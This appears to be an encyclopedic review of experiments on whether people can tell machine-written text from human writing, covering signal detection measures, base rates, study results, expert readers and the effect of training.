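# Human detection of machine-written text and deliberate errors as signs of human authorship

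## What readers are asked to judge, and how the judgment is scored

Human detection of machine-written text means trying to tell, from the text alone, whether a person or a computer program wrote it. Teachers do this with essays, editors with submissions, and nearly everyone now does it with an occasional email. The programs are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text so that they can produce new text. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some writers who fear suspicion have begun to leave mistakes in their work, or add them deliberately, because they think a machine would not make them. Whether this works depends on how readers judge text. In experiments, readers' accuracy has ranged from worse than guessing to perfect, partly because researchers showed them different material and scored their answers differently.

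### Why machine prose has a style

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on one rhetorical habit of these systems, stresses that the model cannot take a token back. Human writers draft and delete in private, but readers see a model's first attempt, including its habits, unless the model writes a draft before its answer.

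Those habits have two sources. Developers first train a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, to predict human text, much of it from the web. They then tune it to follow instructions and give answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of tuning, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), which traces the overuse of em dashes, raters tend to reward organised, clearly structured prose, so tuning selects for it.

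The tuning appears to matter more than the training text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts and academic articles. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. Base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical constructions at roughly human rates. The tuned versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" at more than 150 times the human rate. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model also came closest to human variation.

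Human ratings look like one cause of the style of machine-written text, though outsiders can't tell how large a cause because developers publish little about their tuning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a base and a tuned Llama model continue nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts and listed the words that the tuned version favoured. "Nuanced" went from under one use per million words to 51. They then recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and had them choose between abstracts of the same length on the same subject. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. The preference was slight, but Juzek and Ward argue that training on a great many such choices would entrench it. When the version with more listed words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6%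 of the time, perhaps because they had learned to notice the word.

Asking a model to write like someone else does not remove its own style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports on six models, including GPT 5.2, that wrote reviews imitating particular human authors. On a statistical map of style, each model's reviews still formed their own cluster, and four of the six clusters were some distance from the human reviews.

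Readers probably come to recognise this sameness from text to text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with machine versions of them. The newspaper's variety of grammar and word types barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while tuned models were less varied than the base models of two years before. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found machine vocabulary more varied than human vocabulary, by about two standard deviations, across eight models and five kinds of writing. Both findings can hold because Shan, Lee and Hao scored each document separately, while Gude and colleagues pooled thousands of paragraphs and sorted the words by grammatical behaviour. A model can vary its vocabulary within each document and still write documents that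 are much alike.

### Texts with two authors

Experimenters can be sure a text is wholly human if it was written before language models existed, and wholly machine-written if they generated it with a model themselves, but much real writing is neither. Text that a language model produced counts as machine-written even if a person lightly edited it. In mixed text, the person and the model each did a substantial share of the wording, so the question "did a machine write this?" has no definite answer.

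*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a text's origin is fully recorded, its label depends on the definition of "AI-generated text". The researchers recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts, mostly with a model's help, and logged the origin of every token. They set out seven definitions, five of them already in use among researchers. If a student wrote 300 words of a 400-word essay and a model wrote the other 100, the essay is machine-written under a threshold of 20% machine tokens but human under a threshold of 50%. A sentence-level definition flags individual sentences and does not label the essay as a whole. Another definition depends on what the student asked the model for, so a school that permits help with grammar would flag some of the 100 words and pass the others. Still another flags only phrases that do not occur in a reference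 collection of human writing, regardless of who wrote them.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, argues that different ways of working with a model can produce identical text, so even a perfect reader could not tell which one the writer used. Models also leave fainter traces when they edit than when they write. Shan and colleagues had models edit human documents, producing more than 270,000 versions, and the features that mark generated text mostly failed to separate the edited versions from human writing.

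*MixDetect* (2026) replaces the human-or-machine label with a quantity, which it calculates by multiplying the share of a text that a model changed by how heavily the model changed those parts. Most experiments with human readers keep the yes-or-no question and use only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, so their scores probably overstate how well readers judge mixed texts.

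### Three ways to put the question

In the simplest test, a reader sees one text and says whether a person or a machine wrote it. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, ran this test with 214 participants, using 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by people. The participants were right about 59% of the time.

Other researchers show readers two texts, one written by a person and one by a machine, and ask which is which. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, did this with 254 Czech speakers. The passages were about 100 words long, and both passages in a pair continued the same original text.

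In a less common test, readers look for the point where a text switches from human to machine writing. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a game. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time, knowing that the first sentence was human-written, and stopped when they decided that the current sentence was machine-written. They earned five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early. Players identified the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, with text from models of the GPT-2 generation, which have long since been superseded.

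Blind guessing would give 10% on this test, compared with 50% on the other two, so 23.4% is a better result than it looks. On a looser count of the same rounds, players stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time when the passage contained any. But a player who always waited for the last sentence would score 100% on that count without reading the passage. Some of the students who took part discovered that waiting this way earned points, and Dugan and colleagues had to filter out their answers.

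Judging a single text and judging a pair have the same chance level, but a reader given a pair can compare the two texts and knows that exactly one is machine-written. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study that used both formats and found higher accuracy with pairs. Studies also differ in genre, language, model and readership. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, gathered 30 recent studies on text, images and voices and did not attempt to pool their results. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets judging poetry.

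### Skill and suspicion

In the single-text test, a reader can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so one number cannot describe the reader's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of machine-written texts that the reader calls machine-written. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of human-written texts that the reader calls machine-written. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right, and it equals (H + 1 − F)/2 when half the texts are machine-written.

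Accuracy mixes up how well readers can tell the texts apart with how ready they are to accuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates the two. It supposes that each text gives the reader an impression of more or less machine-likeness, that machine-written texts give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader says "machine" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

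d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.65) is about 0.39 and z(0.35) is about −0.39. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from the two sources, in standard deviations; 0 means that the reader cannot tell them apart. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 for a reader who leans neither way and negative for one who leans toward saying "machine". Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of a jury, where instructions about reasonable doubt change the jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent.

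Take two readers with the same accuracy, one even-handed and one suspicious.

| | Even-handed reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Bias c | 0 | −0.42 |
| Innocent writers accused, per 100 | 35 | 50 |

The suspicious reader is, if anything, slightly better at telling machine-written text from human writing, but wrongly accuses half of the honest writers. Accuracy does not show either fact, and it becomes more misleading as bias grows. In a hypothetical example from Georgeson's course notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, a panel of doctors and a tumour-detecting machine are both 80% accurate, but sensitivity (d′) is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine, which is more inclined to report a tumour.

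Sensitivity also gives a rough way to convert scores between single texts and pairs. Stanislaw and Todorov show that a reader with a given d′ on single texts should judge a proportion Φ(d′/√2) of pairs correctly, where Φ is the inverse of z. The even-handed reader who is 65% accurate on single texts should therefore get about 71% of pairs right with no more skill. Formulas for d′ from pair data usually divide by √2 to put it on the single-text scale, so anyone comparing published values has to check that the researchers did this.

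The conversion's main assumption is that impressions from both sources follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal width particularly doubtful in general, and it may be more so here if human writing varies more than a tuned model's does. A reader with no false alarms or no misses also gets an infinite z. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of texts from that source. The d′ of such a reader therefore depends partly on how many texts the experimenter supplied.

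Texts can differ measurably even when readers' d′ is low. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people, over two series, pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. With GPT-5 as the machine, readers reached a d′ of 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's answer but only 0.27 when asked to pick the person's, although either choice identifies both answers. A simple statistical model using features such as length and punctuation sorted the same material with 92.5% accuracy, so the texts contained differences that most readers did not use.

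### How many of the texts are machine-written

Hit and false alarm rates measure how well a reader detects machine-written text. An accused writer needs to know how often a flag is right, which also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in a given setting that are machine-written.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are machine-written and the other 800 are human. A reader with a hit rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 41% flags 118 of the machine texts and 328 of the human ones. About 26% of those flags are right, and the rest wrongly accuse human writers. A reader with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 190 machine texts and 40 human ones, so about 83% of the flags are right.

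The weaker reader would do better to flag nothing in this pile. That would be right 80% of the time, compared with 59% from reading the texts.

How often a reader's flags are right depends on the share of texts that are machine-written. If that share is 80%, the weaker reader's flags are right about 85% of the time, with no gain in skill. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies these measures to language models as judges, shows that when the share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge multiplies the odds that any given text is machine-written by exactly 16. The weaker reader's flag multiplies those odds by only about 1.4 (its likelihood ratio, 59/41). Experimenters know the share because they set it, but a teacher with thirty essays has to guess it, and for a reader of ordinary skill that guess affects the odds far more than anything in the essay.

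## How well ordinary readers tell machine-written text from human text

Ordinary readers, meaning people recruited without prior testing or training, usually judge between half and two-thirds of texts correctly. In one careful experiment on the models of 2020, they could barely tell machine-written text from human text. Most later results show a weak ability to tell the two apart, combined with a habit of assuming that a person wrote the text, though many researchers summarise scores in this range as "people cannot tell".

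### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared OpenAI's GPT-2 with its much larger successor, GPT-3. They collected 50 human texts in each of three genres (stories, local news and recipes) and had each model write 50 more per genre. They paid 780 online crowd workers to rate five texts each, all a little over 100 words long, on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

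Workers correctly told human text from machine-written text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. The workers did not notice that the task had become harder, since they answered "definitely" about half the time with either model. With GPT-3, they called about two-thirds of all texts human, and two workers who read the same text agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

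Clark and colleagues then tried brief training on 1,170 new workers. Some read instructions on what to look for, some practised on three texts and saw the answers with explanations, and some practised on human and machine texts side by side. The second method worked best, raising accuracy to 55%, the only statistically significant gain. The published figures imply that the hit rate rose from about 36% to 50% while the false alarm rate rose from about 35% to 39%. So the training made workers more ready to say "machine" and also slightly better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

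### Scores with later models

Kalashnikova and colleagues found 59% accuracy across ten genres, based on 7,943 judgments, about 37 per person. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", and practice during the test improved their accuracy by a negligible 0.1–0.2%.

University teachers, who read student prose for a living, do only a little better. In *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?*, Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 lecturers on excerpts resembling German theses. According to Ramos's table of the results, the lecturers recognised 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones. In *DEDICAITE*, a randomised study, 295 university teachers each judged one academic text by either a student or ChatGPT-4.0. They recognised 58% of the ChatGPT texts and 72% of the student texts. Half of the teachers had received detailed instructions on linguistic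 features to look for, but this made no significant difference overall (66% against 63.8%). The instructions did help teachers outside the humanities, who scored 75% with them and 59% without. This implies that the instructions did not help humanities scholars and may even have misled them.

Results for chat are similar. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга* ("Humanity failed the Turing test"), an article by Antipov (2026) for a Russian news site, describes a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on October 26, 2026. The researchers recruited 1,916 judges and compared answers from 636 volunteers and 37 models. Judges who read chat logs recognised 66% of the human replies and 47% of the machine ones. For descriptions of photographs, they recognised 67% and 46%. The chat models that Antipov names, including BlenderBot and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are several generations old.

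In a small follow-up, judges could put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they identified the machine in all ten conversations. They asked about family and feelings, and sometimes recognized the model by its stock refusals, typing speed or message length. Judges no longer identified the machine every time when the researchers switched to a Llama 3 model without safeguards. People reading finished text can't ask questions or see how fast it was typed.

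In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3 rework six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The models followed four instructions, which ranged from simply refining the post to adding a new idea. Each of 214 participants saw one unaltered post and three altered ones. They answered correctly 49.1% of the time, incorrectly 37.7% of the time and "don't know" the rest of the time. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration.

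The breakdown of their figures supports a milder conclusion. Three-quarters of the posts were altered, so participants who leaned towards "human" were bound to score badly overall. Those who gave a definite answer were twice as likely to say "machine" for altered posts (50%) as for untouched ones (25%). With only six originals, some of that difference may come from the particular posts.

The table shows these results as sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), two measures from signal detection theory. Each rate is calculated from the pooled answers of all readers in a group, and the row for Joos and colleagues excludes "don't know" answers.

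| Readers and texts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: crowd workers, GPT-2 | 48% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Clark and colleagues: crowd workers, GPT-3 | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Clark and colleagues: the same after practice texts | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Fiedler and Döpke: lecturers, thesis excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| *DEDICAITE*: university teachers, academic texts | 58% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.19 |
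| Antipov: online judges, chat replies | 47% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Joos and colleagues: LinkedIn users, altered posts | 50% | 25% | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Only the untrained readers of GPT-3 show no ability to tell machine-written text from human text. Every value of c is positive, so all of these groups leaned towards answering "human", but they still mistook between a quarter and two-fifths of the human writers for machines.

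### How strong is the evidence that people cannot tell?

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) answer "no", the bluntest statement of the common conclusion that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text. Visitors to their website, JudgeGPT, read news fragments and rated each on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The machine texts came from six models, from GPT-4 down to small open-weight ones. Over 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, the average slider positions for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations.

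However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, because Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with one another. If the judgments were spread in the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing. A sample that small can't rule out a true gap of about a third of a standard deviation, which would correspond to roughly 57% accuracy, close to what other researchers find. The reported counts also appear inconsistent. The article states that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five fragments, but that would have produced more than 5,000 judgments. The experiment therefore leaves open whether readers can tell machine-written text from human text.

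*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a later analysis of data from the same website, has a related weakness. It reports that 504 participants recognised 58.4% of machine-written texts, and calls this near the 50% expected by chance. But 58.4% is a hit rate, and a reader with no skill could reach it by labelling 58.4% of all texts machine-written.

The same caution applies to their finding about speed. Judgments made in 34 seconds or less were right 47.8% of the time, and slower ones 56.4%. But at least 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments concerned machine text, so slow readers may just have said "machine" more often. Participants also correctly identified machine-written news 58.6% of the time when it was false but only 44.6% when it was true, perhaps because they took a dubious story as evidence of a machine.

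In the broadest review, Ramos concludes that people do not reliably beat chance. Among the results for text, 151 online consumers correctly classified 53.2% of restaurant reviews, 60 trainee teachers 49.9% of school essays, and 576 Hungarian readers 66% of short narratives. For material used to evaluate the writer, such as theses and personal statements, average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%.

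Ramos counts only two of the 24 estimates for text as statistically above 50%. That count depends heavily on Ramos's decision to base uncertainty on the number of readers in each study rather than the number of judgments they made. Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers averaged about 60%, but their margin runs from roughly 48% to 72%, so their result counts as compatible with guessing. Two admissions raters spotted machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and their result also counts as compatible with guessing because there were only two of them. Counting readers is a reasonable way to guard against generalising from a few people, but it can't show that the people tested were guessing.

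Results from open web tests broadly agree with those of the better laboratory studies. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) lets anyone try to tell human from machine-made writing, speech and singing. By July 20, 2026, visitors had made 139,152 judgments, and average accuracy on the three tests ranged from 54.6% to 69.8%.

### Poems, where readers did worse than guess

The result newspapers repeat most often comes from Porter and Machery (2024), who asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Each of 1,634 participants read five real poems by one of the poets and five imitations. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives their accuracy in telling them apart as 46.6%.

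Guessing would have produced 50%, and bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall over more than 16,000 judgments. Readers must have noticed some difference between the poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They said that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human ones. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, the poem that participants most often mistook for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". In a separate experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities such as rhythm and originality, and those who were told nothing about authorship gave the machine's poems higher ratings on average. Porter and Machery suggest that people who rarely read poetry liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand.

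Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, disputes the claim that the poems were indistinguishable from human ones. Nearly all of the imitations used regular metre and four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Davis wrote a rule that classifies a poem as machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of the human and machine poems. Davis devised it after seeing these poems, which inflates that figure, but the rule also correctly classified 85% of the 702 human poems in a published anthology.

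One feature made the poems easy to tell apart, but participants either missed or misread it. Davis expects that people who saw five examples of each kind beforehand would score very high, but did not test this. More than 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but inexperience can't fully explain their mistakes, because the more experienced readers did not do measurably better.

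Current machine-written prose also contains signs of its origin that most readers do not use. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 971 of 973 texts. Elsewhere, it wrongly credited nearly every text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude.

### What moves the score

Genre matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured and factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres. Clark and colleagues found no difference between stories, news and recipes once the machine-written text came from GPT-3. In the boundary-finding game of Dugan and colleagues, some genres were slightly easier. Breaches of common sense made up 26% of the reasons players gave for rejecting recipes, compared with 10% for news and stories. Jakesch and colleagues (2023)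 found some of the lowest scores for prose, 50–52% for people's descriptions of themselves, in six experiments with about 4,600 participants.

The effect of length is less clear. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, readers judged short survey answers with 76% accuracy, but each extra word lowered the odds of a correct judgment, even though a longer text contains more evidence and ought to be easier to judge. The 194 participants in Chein, Martinez and Barone's *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* judged social media posts of about 50 words with 57% accuracy. Comparing such studies reveals little about the effect of length, because the texts also differ in genre and model.

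Readers became worse at detecting machine-written text between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but later results do not show a steady decline. In the study by Joos and colleagues, participants recognised 48.9% of the posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had altered and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3, a much smaller model, and the gap held under all four instructions. On JudgeGPT, readers rated text by GPT-3.5 as slightly more human than text by its successor, GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a capable model with a distinctive style can be easier to recognise than a weaker model with a plainer one. Joos and colleagues found that the identity of the model predicted detection, but how much it had changed a post did not.

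Detection also depends on whether anyone chose among the model's outputs. Chein told Temple University that machine text feels much more human when people refine it or pick the best version, and that the team decided to do neither. Porter and Machery kept the first five poems for each poet, and Joos and colleagues kept the first version of each post. Using unselected text prevents researchers from skewing the result by picking convincing examples. But someone who uses a model for a job application will usually reject the bad drafts, so published scores probably overstate how often readers would notice the machine text people send.

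### Averages, individuals and readers whom nobody has warned

These experiments show that untrained people, asked about one text at a time, do slightly better than chance on average. They provide much less evidence about any one person's ability. An average of 60% could mean that everyone is right 60% of the time, or that a fifth of readers are always right and the rest are guessing.

Most of the studies cannot distinguish between those possibilities because each participant judged so few texts. The teachers in *DEDICAITE* judged one each, the LinkedIn users four and Clark's crowd workers five. Someone guessing blindly on five texts has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so a high score is weak evidence of skill. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two of them by ChatGPT-4o. The average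 result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the machine's stories from the human one, more than chance would explain. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing detect machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

The experiments also begin by asking readers who wrote the text, which makes them more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary email. Ramos includes one study that varied whether participants were warned. Those who knew their conversation partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 21 people took part, and they were chatting, not reading prose.

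Joos and colleagues came closer to everyday reading. Their participants rated the posts for trustworthiness before anyone mentioned AI, and altered posts scored almost the same as untouched ones, with a difference of 0.016 on a five-point scale. Most readers either did not notice the alterations or did not mind them. Afterwards, 64% said they had considered whether a post sounded like AI, but some may have formed that suspicion only when the researchers asked about it.

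Readers who haven't been warned about machine-written text probably catch less of it than the participants in these experiments did, since even forewarned readers tend to judge texts to be human. But they may have the advantage of knowing the writer. A teacher who has read a student's work all year, or someone who gets a colleague's emails every day, can compare a new text with the old ones. Participants in most experiments can't do this, because Joos and colleagues hid the authors' names and most other researchers also show readers texts by strangers.

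## Why some readers do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five readers who could tell nearly every time whether a text was machine-written. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

### Five readers and 300 articles

The articles were English non-fiction, averaging about 700 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart from the title, the subtitle and an approximate length. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title, in batches of 60. They judged whether a human or a machine wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They earned about $2 an article and got no feedback on whether their judgments were right.

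Russell and colleagues first asked five freelancers to judge 60 articles, some written by people and the rest by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers had never used a language model or had used one only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, little better than guessing, yet their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and judged 58 of the articles correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people who often used models for writing or editing. On the same articles, the five frequent users flagged an average of 93% of the machine-written ones and 3% of the human ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the other four readers.

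Only the five frequent users judged the remaining batches, which included text from other models and text disguised as human writing. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the false alarm rate, in percent.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| Reader 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
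| Reader 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| Reader 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Reader 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority of the five | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. For the disguised batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they relied on, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid them. At least three of the five readers recognized each article in both batches as machine-written.

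Individual readers did worse than the bottom row suggests. Reader 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When o1-pro used them, this reader caught 17% of its articles, and none in the disguised batch. Reader 2, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses. In the Claude batch, this reader missed a fifth of the machine articles and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human ones. Reader 1 caught 90% of the disguised articles but also flagged seven human ones.

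### What a vote adds

Averaged over all 300 articles, each of the five was right about 91% of the time. Voting explains how they got from there to 299 out of 300. If five readers judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three of the readers are right. Their sum is 99.1% if each reader is right 90% of the time, and 66.5% if each is right 59% of the time, which is about the usual score for untrained people. A panel of untrained readers would need about 160 independent members to reach 99%, so voting can't explain most of the gap between Russell's panel and everyone else.

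Readers' judgments are not independent, because they read the same text and often share beliefs about machines. In the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants found the machine's passage easier to read than the human one about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. A clumsy human passage would mislead most of a panel that shared this assumption, and adding more such readers would not help.

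When a shared belief pushes accuracy below 50%, voting lowers it further. Porter and Machery's poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five such readers, even if they judged independently, would be right about 44% of the time.

A vote also magnifies the judges' bias. The online judges in the study that Antipov describes leaned towards answering "human". A majority of five would recognise about 44% of machine replies, down from 47% for one judge, and 78% of human ones, up from 66%. The panel would still be more accurate overall.

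Russell's readers seem to have avoided this problem by looking for different things. Their explanations mostly cited overused words and formulaic sentences, but each reader had favourite clues. If their errors had been fully independent, the rates in the table would predict about 1.3 wrong panel verdicts in 300 articles, and the panel gave one. One error is too few to establish independence, but five readers with the same blind spots would all have misjudged the articles that fooled reader 3.

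### High scores in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also found readers who did far better than chance, on a much wider range of material. Their 19 annotators judged nearly 9,000 examples and were right 87.6% of the time on average. The examples came from 16 collections of text in nine languages and nine domains, such as news, student essays and tweets, with machine versions written by eleven models. The annotators were native speakers of the languages they judged, and all were students or researchers in language technology with experience of machine-written text. Several had spent a year or two studying how to detect it.

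In most of the collections, annotators saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the human one. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, 87.6% on pairs corresponds to roughly 79% on single texts. In the two collections that used single texts, one annotator correctly judged 80% of Russian academic summaries, and another scored 50.1% on 900 tweets in Arabic dialects, which is about chance. Even with pairs, an annotator comparing Vietnamese Wikipedia articles with machine versions scored 50.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models reproduce Wikipedia's style well because it is so common in their training data.

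Some readers may have earned near-perfect scores by noticing formatting rather than judging the prose. Machine texts often had bullet points and formatting symbols, while many human texts were plain blocks, perhaps because someone had stripped the formatting when collecting them. In nearly half of the tests, annotators had also seen labelled examples beforehand.

Wang and colleagues then had the annotators write new instructions for the models, meant to remove the differences they had noticed. The annotators asked for specific details and discouraged formulaic structure. When they judged the new versions in 13 of the collections, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%, or roughly 66% on the single-text scale. Much of their advantage had depended on models writing in their default style.

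Russell's readers also lost some of their advantage, although their combined vote didn't show it. Individually, they averaged 95% on the first batch and 83% on the disguised one.

### Learning from the right answers

Russell's readers had no training, and Wang's annotators were trained before the study. Milička and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can learn to detect machine-written text. Each participant judged 17 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair written by GPT-4o. Participants randomly assigned to the feedback group were told after each pair which passage was the machine's, but not how they could have known. The others saw their results only at the end.

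Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. On the single-text scale, those scores are roughly 61% and 54%. With feedback, each further pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, so the average understates how well participants were doing by the end. Participants without feedback did not improve.

Because participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback, this experiment is the best evidence that people can learn to detect machine-written text, and that detection isn't only a talent some have. It ended after 17 pairs, so it can't show how much training could improve detection. It also can't show whether the skill would carry over to another model's prose.

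Participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, and those with and without feedback were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, the odds of being right fell by about 13% with each step up the scale, and participants who were completely sure were right less than half the time. With feedback, participants at the top of the scale did far better.

Firm but mistaken beliefs probably explain this. Participants without feedback expected machine prose to be static and formal, like an administrative document, and some were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a false rule. Feedback weakened but did not remove their tendency to attribute the more readable passage to a person. A teacher who feels certain that a machine wrote an essay, but has never found out whether such judgments were right, may therefore be no more reliable than one who hesitates.

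### Exposure, effort, selection and easy texts

Russell and colleagues attribute their readers' skill to frequent use of language models for writing. The backgrounds of the four freelancers who did badly support this. Three worked with words, as a writer, an English tutor and copywriter, and a transcriber and editor, but they had used models a few times at most. The fourth used several models every day, but not for writing. Neither working with text nor using chatbots seems to be enough on its own.

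Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found that how often participants said they used language models did not predict their accuracy in either group.

The two findings may be compatible. Milička's question covered any kind of use, and someone who asks a chatbot for quick facts or computer code sees little of its prose. Someone who edits machine drafts for a living reads hundreds of texts they know came from a machine. That would work like the feedback in the Czech experiment, only more slowly, although neither study tested this.

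Knowing the subject does not seem to help much. In studies that Ramos reviewed, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell a machine's answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from experts' answers. Running coaches often could not tell whether a person or a machine had written a half-marathon training plan. These professionals can recognize good advice, but machine-written advice can also be good.

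Effort may matter, but it can't explain the gap within Russell's experiment, where the four freelancers who guessed had the same pay and instructions as the five who did not. All of them had to write a paragraph about each article, which forces a reader to pay attention. A batch took an estimated six to eight hours, and readers could take breaks. On the JudgeGPT website, by contrast, Loth and colleagues saw accuracy decline after about 30 judgments, when tired visitors increasingly called everything fake.

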